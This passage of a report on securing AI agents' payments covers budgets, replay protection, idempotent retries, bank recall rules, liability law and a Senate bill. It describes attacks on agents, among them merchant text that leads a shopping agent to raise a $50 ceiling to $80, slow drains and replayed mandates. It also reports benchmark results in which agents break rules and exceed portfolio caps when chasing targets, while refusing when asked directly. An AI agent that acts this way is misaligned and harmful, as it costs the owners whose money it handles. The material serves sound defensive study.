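The budget resets each session, so an attacker who kept misleading the agent for ten sessions could take more than $45,000. A limit over a rolling period, like AESP's, would close that gap. Lowering the budget would also help, but the budget has to cover ordinary trading costs too. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and in three of them the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions. Ghosh suggests a budget that grows with trading volume or counts only costs above the expected level.

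The allowlist stopped all ten drains because the attacker's pool was not on it. A gate that required transactions to pass both the allowlist and Proof-Gated Signing would therefore have prevented all 140 harmful scenarios, but it would have allowed only 100 of the 120 harmless ones. It would still miss a slow drain through an approved pool.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only completed transactions and only the assets that the gate tracks, so it excludes collectibles, for example. Like the guarantees of Proof-Carrying Contracts, it assumes that the policy expresses what the owner wants and that the agent cannot sign on its own. It also assumes that true prices lie within the band and that token contracts report balances correctly.

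Owners can grant authority to spend their tokens outside the transactions that the gate checks. For example, an owner can sign a permit, a message that lets someone else take tokens later, without sending a transaction. The gate also checks only the allowances it has detected, so it may miss one that the owner granted last year.

*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes building post-conditions into Ethereum itself. The draft standard would let a contract inspect everything a transaction had changed and undo those changes. The sender would still pay the network fee, because otherwise attackers could fill blocks with failing transactions for free. The draft warns that an old allowance remains usable in other people's transactions, where the owner's conditions do not run. A condition also cannot control what happens later, such as the second half of a transfer to another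 blockchain.

Forshtat and colleagues also point out that a transaction can affect its own check. If a post-condition looks up a price after the agent's calls have run, those calls may have moved the price. They recommend fixing such reference values when the owner signs, as Ghosh's gate does with its minimum amounts.

### Why a bank transfer has no equivalent undo

The wallet can undo a swap because the payment, the return and the check are part of one transaction. A domestic bank transfer consists of three account updates at different institutions, as BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) explains. The firm's bank debits the firm, the supplier's bank credits the supplier, and the central bank moves money between the two banks. The firm cannot attach a condition that cancels all three updates if the result is wrong.

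Banks are experimenting with something closer to the wallet's all-or-nothing transaction. BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) reports on Project Agorá, a prototype from eight central banks and more than 40 financial institutions. After the banks complete their checks and lock the necessary balances, either every part of a cross-border payment settles or none does. All-or-nothing settlement does not by itself check whether the payee or amount is right.

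After an ordinary euro transfer, the firm can only ask for its money back. Suppose it discovers that it sent the €4,800 for invoice 204 to the wrong account. According to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025), the firm has 13 months to request a recall for a wrong account number or amount, but only the recipient can agree to it. The recipient's bank has 15 banking business days to answer, and no response from the recipient counts as a refusal.

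The rules are slightly better for duplicate payments, technical errors and fraud, because the recipient's bank may return the money itself if the law or an agreement with its customer allows it. The firm's bank must start the recall within ten banking business days for a duplicate or a technical error, and within 13 months for fraud. Even then, the bank may be unable to recover money the recipient has already spent.

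## Replay, retries and payments whose outcome is unknown

A recall may not recover a duplicate payment, so the gate has to stop the second order before it leaves the firm. Replay means using a valid authorization more often than intended or somewhere other than intended. The invoice, account number and grant may all be unchanged since the owner approved the payment, so a replayed authorization need not be stale. The problem is that the agent has already used the approval, or that someone is using it for a different purpose.

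Suppose the owner approves the payment of invoice 204 at 10:00:00, and the approval expires after 60 seconds. Three things can go wrong in that minute:

- The agent reuses the approval in the same context. A faulty scheduler submits it at 10:00:05 and again at 10:00:20, and the supplier receives €9,600.
- Someone uses the approval in another context. A person who can read the firm's debugging logs copies it and presents it to a different merchant, or the agent uses it for another invoice of €4,800.
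- The agent retries honestly. It submits the approval at 10:00:05, the bank's reply gets lost, and the agent tries again at 10:00:35.

The expiry time stops none of these, because they all happen before 10:01:00. A shorter expiry would help little, since a program can send hundreds of copies within a second. The gate also can't distinguish a legitimate retry from a faulty repeat, because it receives the same message twice in both cases. Simply refusing the second message prevents a second payment but doesn't show the agent whether the first one went through.

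### Binding to the context and single use

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) combines two remedies in a verifier designed for AP2's signed mandates. Every payment request must pass the verifier before it reaches the merchant or the payment company.

The first remedy ties each mandate to its context with a hash:

H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

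SHA256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins the values, and the scope is the operation that the mandate allows. The signed mandate contains H. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes the hash from facts about the request, such as the agent's authenticated identity and the merchant's address. If someone presents the mandate to another merchant, the two hashes differ.

The second remedy is a nonce in each mandate. In a single atomic step, the verifier looks up the nonce in a register and adds it, so two copies of a mandate that arrive together cannot both pass.

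The verifier handles each request in this order:

1. It reads the mandate.
2. It checks the signature and rejects a mandate that is more than 60 seconds old.
3. It computes the context hash and compares it with the signed one.
4. It tries to add the nonce to the register. If the nonce is already there, it rejects the request as a replay.
5. It accepts the request and forwards it.

If the verifier used up the nonce before checking the signature and context, anyone who knew the nonce could block the payment by sending a forged request.

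A mandate needs both context binding and a nonce. Binding alone lets an exact copy through because the copy has the same context as the original. A nonce alone doesn't stop a thief who takes the mandate to the wrong merchant before the agent uses it, because the nonce is still unused.

### What the simulation measured

Lan and colleagues compared their verifier with a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times. They simulated three attacks, with many requests running at once: replay in the same context, replay in another context, and redirection to a different context. The verifier stopped every attack and the baseline stopped none. The verifier's nonce check alone stopped only same-context replay, and its context binding alone stopped only the other two attacks.

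These results are close to what the design guarantees, because the baseline lacked the checks needed to stop the attacks. They show that the program works but don't measure how often such attacks occur. The researchers also report no false alarms, but the verifier rejects any second use of a nonce, even in an honest retry, so they evidently don't count those rejections as false alarms.

At 10,000 transactions per second, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request. Most of that time was spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do. The context hash took about 0.2 milliseconds and the register about 1 millisecond.

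The register used at most about 12 megabytes, but the test of its size lasted only ten seconds, so it never held more than about 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, a register that keeps nonces for 60 seconds would hold 600,000 and need about 72 megabytes, which is still very little for a payment company.

### Whether AP2 still has these gaps

Lan and colleagues found that AP2 did not require mandates to be single-use, or require a check at the moment of payment that the mandate was meant for that merchant. The current specification, version 0.2, largely fixes the second problem. A closed payment mandate includes the payee, the amount and a hash that ties it to one checkout. The merchant must also compare the hash in the checkout mandate with its latest version of the checkout. If everyone makes the required checks, a stolen mandate cannot pay for an unrelated purchase.

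The rules on single use are weaker. The open mandate lets the firm's agent spend up to €300 on toner at either of two shops, but a corrupted agent could sign a closed mandate for €264 at each shop and spend €528. A register of the closed mandates' nonces would not detect this, because both mandates would have the right context and a fresh nonce. Someone has to record that the agent has already used the open mandate.

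AP2 gives this duty to the shopping agent, which must not present the open mandate again unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. Yet the specification also tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker, and suggests that ordinary code, rather than the model, check each closed mandate before signing it. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 requires this only where the mandate has a condition on repeated use or total spending that they must track. A payment company is better placed than either shop to catch the double purchase, because it may see both payments.

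### One payment accepted 248 times

Replay can also cost the seller money. x402, a protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent request a web resource, such as a one-cent weather report, and pay for it in the same exchange. The server replies to the request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment attached. The server then asks a company called a facilitator to verify the payment and submit it to a blockchain, and delivers the resource.

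The token's contract on the blockchain accepts each signed payment only once, but the server may still deliver many times because it can approve several copies before the blockchain processes the first. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent 1,000 copies of one $0.001 payment at the same time to a live server that used a test network. In the round with the most duplicates, the server delivered 248 times for one payment.

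In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the race on Coinbase's official facilitator, using their own merchant and a real blockchain. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. The merchant delivered twice for one payment in 6% of the rounds, and never more than twice. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the seller sets up its server.

Reusing a payment for a different resource worked more reliably. In all 100 rounds of another test, a payment signed for one resource was also accepted for a second resource at the same price. The signature covers the payee and the amount but not the resource. Of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's registry, 331 offered several resources at the same price, but Ling and colleagues did not check how many of them would accept a payment signed for a different resource.

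The payer can lose money too if an authorization covers a total rather than a single payment. Under a variant of x402 called "upto", the agent signs a spending cap, and the seller deducts the cost of each request from it. Because the deductions have no nonce, someone who copies a $1.00 authorization can make up to 99 further calls at $0.01 each. The attack worked in all ten of Ling and colleagues' trials.

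### Claiming the payment before delivering

Li and colleagues prove a condition under which a server does not deliver twice. Before delivering, the server must claim the pair

(payment identifier, resource identifier)

in one atomic step and keep the claim for a time T. It must also reject payments whose timestamp differs from the current time by more than W, where W is less than T. No replay can then succeed during T. Without the claim, a server can end up delivering n times for n copies.

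The server also has to check that the payer signed for this particular resource. Otherwise, it would accept the same payment once for each resource on the site, because each pair of payment and resource would be new.

The claim should use the payment's identifier rather than a hash of the message as it arrived. An extra space can change the hash without changing the payment, and the server would then treat a copy as a new payment.

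### How long to remember a used identifier

After T, the server no longer has a record of the payment and relies on the timestamp to reject a replay. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the timestamp is close to the time of first use. That assumption fails if the payer gives the payment a future timestamp. In the table, W is 60 seconds, T is 90 seconds, and the agent first uses each payment at 10:00:00.

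| Time | Payment dated 10:00:00 | Payment dated 10:01:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Accepted | Accepted, since it is only 60 seconds ahead |
| 10:00:30 | A copy fails because of the claim | A copy fails because of the claim |
| 10:01:30 | The claim expires | The claim expires |
| 10:01:45 | A copy fails because it is too old | A copy succeeds |
| 10:02:01 | A copy fails because it is too old | A copy fails because it is too old |

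To close the gap, the server must remember the second payment until 10:02:00, which is 2W after its first use. In general,

time to remember ≥ greatest accepted age + greatest accepted advance

Lan and colleagues' verifier doesn't limit how far in the future a mandate can be dated. If a mandate is dated 11:00:00 and the agent first uses it at 10:00:00, the verifier discards the nonce at 10:01:00 but accepts the mandate until 11:01:00. A corrupted agent could therefore use it about once a minute for an hour. An agent that signs its own mandates can choose the date, though an outsider can't change it without invalidating the signature.

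Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds. If the verifier accepts mandates up to 60 seconds old, or timestamped up to five seconds ahead of its own clock, it must store each nonce for at least 65 seconds. A small firm can keep a permanent list of every invoice it has paid, since the list takes up hardly any space.

### Repairs to x402

Both groups of researchers want the payer's signature to cover the requested resource. Ling and colleagues would include a hash of the whole request, so that nobody could attach the payment to a different request. They would also have the facilitator lock each nonce as "pending" until the blockchain confirms the payment, then mark it as used. The facilitator would reject a second copy of the payment in either state.

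Li and colleagues add that sellers should wait longer before delivering something valuable, because a blockchain can occasionally drop a recent transaction. None of the three families of x402 software they audited tied the payment to the resource. One program, in its stricter mode, avoided duplicates by waiting for settlement before delivering.

Ling and colleagues report a partial fix in x402's code for the Solana blockchain, which since March 2026 has kept a record of each payment for 120 seconds to detect duplicates. The records are held only in memory, so a restart erases them, and two copies of the program do not share them. The researchers propose adding the same check on Ethereum-type networks such as Base, which carried about 54% of x402 transactions. Both groups have reported their findings to the companies concerned.

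### When the reply gets lost

If the bank's reply to a payment order gets lost, the agent has no record of what happened after it sent the order. The order may never have arrived, the bank may have refused it, or the supplier may already have the money.

An x402 payment can appear to have failed when it hasn't. If the facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms a payment, it may report a failure, but Ling and colleagues point out that the payment can still go through. Li and colleagues produced a different case on a test network by copying a signed payment and submitting it to the blockchain before the facilitator did. The payer's money went to the seller, but the facilitator's own attempt failed because the nonce was already used, and the server responded that payment was still required. An agent that relied on this response and signed a new payment would have paid twice.

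The new payment would have had a new nonce, so a check on nonces would not have caught it. Each nonce identifies a single authorization, so the gate also needs an action identifier that stays the same across repeated requests and authorizations.

For invoice 204, the identifier could combine the supplier's number in the firm's register with the invoice number. The gate has to build it from the firm's records, because a model might generate a new identifier for each attempt. The payee and amount alone would not be enough, since a supplier can send two genuine invoices for €4,800. If the firm pays an invoice in instalments, each instalment needs its own number.

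The gate stores its verdict and the outcome under this identifier. If the agent repeats the request, the gate returns the stored answer and sends no new order, much as Salas's central service does with duplicate proposals. Programmers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If the second request has the same identifier but a different amount, the gate should refuse it, because the stored answer is about a different payment.

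### Why an interrupted attempt counts as uncertain

The gate itself may crash while it is sending an order. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) sets out rules for this case. It is an individual proposal in the form of an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards. It has not been adopted as a standard.

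Before sending an order, the gate uses up the approval and stores a record that it is about to send this exact order. It adds the result to the record later. This sequence resembles Zhu and Wang's budget protocol.

Suppose the gate crashes at 10:00:05 and restarts at 10:02:00. It finds a record that it was about to pay invoice 204, but no record of the result. Zhu and Wang's protocol would keep the money in quarantine, because the order may have gone out. Schrock likewise requires the gate to treat the outcome as uncertain and forbids it from treating the approval as unused. Otherwise, the gate might send a second order, and the firm could pay €9,600.

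A timeout, a lost connection or an error message from the firm's own software does not count as proof of failure. Combined with the stored answers, Schrock's three outcomes lead to these responses:

| Outcome | Evidence | Response if the agent asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The bank confirms this exact payment | Return the earlier confirmation |
| Failed | The bank confirms that the order had no effect | Return the earlier failure; another attempt counts as a new action and needs every check again |
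| Indeterminate | Nothing reliable shows whether the payment happened | Send nothing, and find out from the bank |

Finding out what happened to the payment is called reconciliation. The gate must verify that the answer comes from the bank and matches the original order's identifier, account and amount. An email supposedly from the supplier saying the money never arrived is not enough, since a fraudster could send it to trigger a second payment. Even if the bank confirms that the payment failed, the old approval does not become valid again.

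Schrock reports no tests of the proposal. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol, it depends on a bank or payment company that can report the outcome of a particular order.

### When the outside system does not recognize repeats

Some payment services let the customer attach an identifier, often called an idempotency key, to each order. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. The gate can use its action identifier as the key.

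Resending an order is then safe only while the service still stores the key. If the service deletes keys after 24 hours and the gate resends Friday's order on Monday, the supplier gets the money twice. Schrock's stricter rule does not allow the gate to resend merely because a timeout has passed, even if the service detects repeats.

For an ordinary x402 payment of a fixed amount, resubmitting the same signed payment can't move the money twice, because the token's contract accepts its nonce only once. Signing a new payment could pay twice, so the agent's software should first check on the blockchain whether the first payment's nonce has been used.

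If the firm's bank does not recognize repeated orders, the gate must not resend the order for invoice 204. It can search the account's transactions for a €4,800 payment to the supplier with that reference. If it finds one, the invoice has been paid. If it doesn't, the bank may still be processing the order, so the gate needs the bank to confirm that the order has been rejected or cancelled. Until then, the money stays reserved and the supplier has to wait.

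If the supplier can't wait, the owner may decide to pay again and risk having to ask for €4,800 back. Paying again should require a new approval for one exact payment, given by someone who knows the first order may still go through. The agent should never send the second payment as an automatic retry.

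## Payments that pass every check and are still wrong

If every constraint described so far works, the gate checks invoice 204 against a current grant, traces the amount and account number to good sources, and pays exactly once. The owner may still later wish the agent had not paid. The main objection to these constraints is that they cannot prevent this.

1. The gate enforces what somebody wrote, such as a grant, a policy or a contract clause.
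2. What somebody wrote can differ from what the owner wants.
3. Where the two differ, some payments satisfy the text but harm the owner.
4. A gate that works perfectly will therefore accept some harmful payments.

A payment is authorized if it satisfies the grant, and intended if the owner would want it knowing the facts. Proofs and fresh verdicts check only the grant's written conditions, so they don't make an authorized payment more likely to be intended.

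The first premise is true by design, because inferring the owner's wishes would make the gate itself depend on a language model. The second premise is hard to deny. The third holds only when the text permits more than the owner wants, so an owner who is unsure should write the narrower rule.

An authorized payment can be wrong for several reasons, and they need different remedies:

- The policy is wrong. The owner types €50,000 instead of €5,000. Somebody who reads the policy before it takes effect can catch this.
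- The policy is right but has a gap. Every limit is correct, but no rule requires the goods to have arrived, so the agent pays for chairs that the supplier never delivered. The owner can add the rule after thinking of it, which often means after the first loss.
- No formula captures the choice. One approved supplier offers chairs for €4,600 and sometimes delivers late. Another charges €4,800 and once helped the firm through a bad month. The owner could write "choose the cheapest" or give punctuality a weight, but might reject the result on seeing the two offers.

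### A valid signature on a manipulated purchase

AP2's signatures protect the details of a purchase once someone has signed them. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined how an attacker could influence those details beforehand. They divided a payment into five phases, from setting up keys to storing records, and compared five ways of deploying the protocol. These range from one shopping agent that deals with one merchant's agent to a platform where buyer and seller share the same tools. For each, they worked out who could attack, at what point, with what access and for what purpose. This produced 48 threats in five families:

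| Family | Threats | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated meaning | 10 | The mandate differs from what the user wanted |
| False authority | 9 | A signature or request counts as coming from the wrong party |
| Untrustworthy components | 13 | The system relies on altered software, tools or directories |
| Broken links between steps | 9 | The payment uses different conditions from those the user approved |
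| Missing accountability | 7 | The records do not identify who was responsible |

To rank the threats, Aviv and colleagues combined two scores from 0 to 10. One rates the technical severity of the attack, and the other rates how far features of the agent, such as its autonomy and use of tools, make it worse:

severity = 0.97 × (technical score + agent score) ÷ 2

The factor is 0.97 because the attacks had worked in demonstrations, but the researchers assumed they had not worked in real use. Planting misleading text before the user signs scores 8.3 and 6.5, which gives 7.2, just inside the "high" band that starts at 7.0. Eight of the 48 threats reach that band in at least one deployment. Eight outside raters scored a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. The ranking is therefore fairly reproducible, but it rates threats to systems without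 defences and does not measure how often attacks happen.

In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant's terms and price quote suggest that the checkout may need some headroom, so the agent drafts an open mandate with a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. A helper agent is supposed to flag such departures from the request, but somebody has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom, gets no warning, and signs. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

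Every signature in this purchase is valid, and the price is within the mandate. Checking the mandates more carefully afterwards would not reveal the problem, because the manipulation came before the signature. But the attack works only if several weaknesses are all present. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their demonstration shows that such a purchase is possible, but not how easily the attack would succeed against a real shop and a careful provider.

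They propose three defences against this attack. A fixed rule outside the model determines when to alert the user. Text from a merchant may report a price or a fee, but it can't justify raising a ceiling or removing a restriction. The approval screen shows the exact maximum, warns the user if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and rejects a maximum above the user's limit.

The last defence works only if the screen gets the $50 limit directly from the user, for instance through a form. If the limit goes through the model, a manipulated model can change it to $80.

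The other demonstrations involve shared tools, poorly separated customer data, an outdated version of the protocol, and false information about fraud risk. The researchers recommend countering these by accepting each tool from only one named server, keeping each merchant's data separate, refusing to fall back to the old protocol version, and accepting risk information only if an authorized source has signed it.

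### Breaking rules with permitted tools

An agent can also choose a harmful action when no attacker is involved. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests this with EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in five simulated settings: managing a portfolio, quoting market prices, giving financial advice and credit, hiring, and running an online platform. The agents use tools to take actions such as placing a trade or setting a wage. The tools carry out forbidden actions as well as allowed ones, so a violation is avoided only if the model chooses not to commit it.

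Across the eight models tested, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-5.4's rate was 10.7%. These rates exclude cases in which the agent did nothing. The last column of the table lists the information a gate would need to stop each kind of violation.

| Violation | Example | Range across models | What a gate would need |
|---|---|---|---|
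| Breaking a numerical rule | A wage below the legal minimum | 2.7% to 54.6% | The legal limit |
| Deception | An advertised price that omits the service fee | 7.0% to 28.1% | The full price and a check of the wording |
| Discrimination | A lower salary offer to a woman with an identical profile | 0% to 57.0% | The offers to comparable candidates |
| Misuse of private data | Advice based on a client's transaction history without permission | 17.7% to 41.7% | The purposes the client agreed to |

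A gate can enforce a minimum wage as easily as the firm's €5,000 limit, so an owner can close the gaps that allowed these violations. Discrimination is harder to detect because each salary offer may be lawful by itself. A model's good record in one category also does not carry over to another. GLM-5 never discriminated in these tests but had the highest rate of privacy violations.

The researchers varied the source of the pressure to break a rule. In some cases the user asked for the violation, in others a simulated manager or client pushed for it, and in the rest the agent only had a target to meet. With only a target, the models still broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. Six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked.

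The pattern was reversed in one group of cases, where the agent managed a portfolio with a cap on its holdings of a risky asset. No model exceeded the cap when the user asked it to. When given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so in over 30%. An owner who tests an agent by asking it to break a rule could therefore see it refuse, yet still have it break the rule in ordinary work. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with rising targets, and some that had complied at first began to break rules.

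None of the eight models is a current flagship, so newer agents may do better. The judgments are also less certain for some kinds of deception and privacy violation, because another language model scored these and agreed with human reviewers in 89.1% of a sample. For the numerical rules, a program compared the value in the tool call with the limit.

### What limits and templates can do

Tight limits are the best reply to the objection, because they don't depend on anyone knowing what the owner wants. Even if the policy has a gap and the agent has been misled, the firm cannot pay out more than €10,000 in a day. An owner can also give the agent a separate account with little money in it. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that Robinhood's agents trade from a separately funded account and that Coinbase lets customers cap the size of each trade.

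A spending limit caps the loss in each period but not the total loss. With a limit of €10,000 a day, an unnoticed error could cost €200,000 in 20 working days. Ghosh's slow drains similarly stayed within each session's budget. The limit must also come from the owner rather than from the agent's conversation with a merchant, because the merchant in the camera purchase raised the ceiling. Spending limits count only money going out, so they don't catch underpayments. A wage below the legal minimum costs less than a lawful one, so it passes every spending limit, but the firm may later face a claim for the difference.

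Reviewed templates address the second premise. The owner of a small firm should not have to write a payment policy from scratch. If a thousand firms use the same template, the first one to pay for undelivered chairs can report the gap, and the others get the corrected version before they lose money the same way.

However, review does not find every gap. Liao and colleagues' comparison with handmade contracts did not reveal the missing rule that let an attacker redirect a rent payment under TraceGrant. Every firm that uses the template has such a gap until somebody finds it. The owner also has to fill in the amounts and account numbers, and can mistype them. And a template doesn't include the owner's preference between two chair suppliers.

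### The cost of asking too often

The owner can decide cases that the rules don't settle. For example, the agent could pay routine invoices by itself but show the owner the two offers for chairs side by side.

It works less well for catching wrong payments, because most unusual payments are legitimate. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the gate sends the owner 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the good ones, the rates Wang hoped AESP would reach. Out of 10,000 payments, the owner would see 9 wrong ones and about 500 good ones, so only one request in 57 would deserve a refusal. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 17 hours, and an owner who has approved 56 harmless requests may not read the next one closely.

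If the gate sent fewer requests, it would probably miss more of the wrong payments. But asking about every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted in Realtid's Swedish report *Bankerna*, points out that consumers approve goals rather than every click.

The owner's answer also depends on what the request contains. The camera buyer approved the $80 ceiling with the merchant's explanation next to it. A request should therefore show the exact amount and payee, what differs from earlier payments, and the owner's original instruction, all taken from the gate's records rather than the agent's summary. However, the owner will never see a request for a wrong payment that looks routine.

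### Who bears the loss under American law

Whether the law protects a consumer from a mistaken payment depends largely on whether the payment counts as authorized, and an agent's mistake often does. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E protect American consumers against unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts. According to Bankrate, a consumer who reports such a transfer within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most $500. But if a consumer gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorized, even those the consumer did not intend. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm briefing republished by Mondaq, explains this rule and the rules for other kinds of payment.

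Credit cards give the customer more recourse. A card payment counts as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss. The right to dispute a charge may not exist on newer payment systems, and American Banker reports a warning that consumers who switch to them could have few means of redress.

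Experian's *What Is Regulation E and How Can It Help You?* notes that Regulation E does not apply to business accounts, so a firm that pays invoices gets less protection than a consumer. Commercial payment orders come under state law. If the bank and the firm have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the firm, even if nobody authorized it. If the firm in this report were American, it would therefore usually have to recover the €4,800 from the recipient or the agent's supplier.

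In autumn 2026, several large American banks also changed their terms. Citi now holds customers responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when they exceed what the customer allowed. Realtid reports that customers remain responsible until the bank learns that the agent's permission has ended, and must keep proof that they withdrew it. A consultant quoted by Realtid asks what happens if the customer can prove the withdrawal but the agent keeps acting.

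Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that such terms do not automatically override federal consumer law. The terms matter most where the law already treats the payment as authorized. A few companies offer more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

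The law is least clear between the user and the company that provides the agent. Visa requires such companies to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. Goodwin notes that following the network's rules does not protect a provider from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority, but existing law does not settle whether such a claim would succeed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that researchers argue nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent misreads an order and loses the money on an unauthorized bet. That may be true of a trading loss, but it is too broad for card purchases, where the customer can sometimes recover the money from the merchant.

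### What a signed record can prove

Signed records settle some disputes. AP2's mandates and receipts identify the key that signed, the exact checkout, the payee and the amount. If a merchant charges more than the signed checkout, or a user falsely denies approving it, the records can show who is right.

Signed records can leave a manipulated user worse off than having no record, because they do not show what the user originally asked for, what the agent had read, or why a limit changed. In a dispute over the camera, they would contain an approved ceiling of $80 and a charge of $80, which supports the merchant.

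Aviv and colleagues found other gaps in the records, which may name only a marketplace when a seller behind it set the terms, and may omit what the approval screen displayed. Rules on deleting data can also cause evidence to be erased before a dispute begins. The researchers want agents' payment systems to link the signed record to the information that shaped it. A user can do some of this by saving the original instruction and the offer outside the agent's control. A copy of everything the agent read would be better evidence, but it would also contain a lot of private information.

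### The AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give consumers' agents legal duties that go beyond the written grant. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it later that month, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

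The discussion draft of the bill, which Senator Mark Warner's office published on 29 June, would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit agents that users have chosen. Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The draft would also let the FTC set the scope of an agent's access for particular kinds of business, and those scopes could serve as an official template.

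Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It must act as carefully as a prudent person would and keep records that the user can see. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. Buying the $80 camera would be a violation even though the user had signed the mandate, because the user had asked to spend at most $50. The standard also covers payments allowed by a gap in a policy, such as paying for chairs that never arrived, if a court or the FTC finds that the user could reasonably expect better.

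The duties would not by themselves get the user's $30 back. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not allocate losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorization. The bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user. The statutes it cites include neither the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nor the Truth in Lending Act, which governs credit cards, so those two acts' rules on authorized payments would apparently stay unchanged.

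The FTC would handle enforcement. It could remove a provider from the register and, when setting fines, would count each affected user as a separate violation. These penalties give providers a reason to prevent mistakes. For the losses that remain, the draft only sets up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, and it mentions only harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers.
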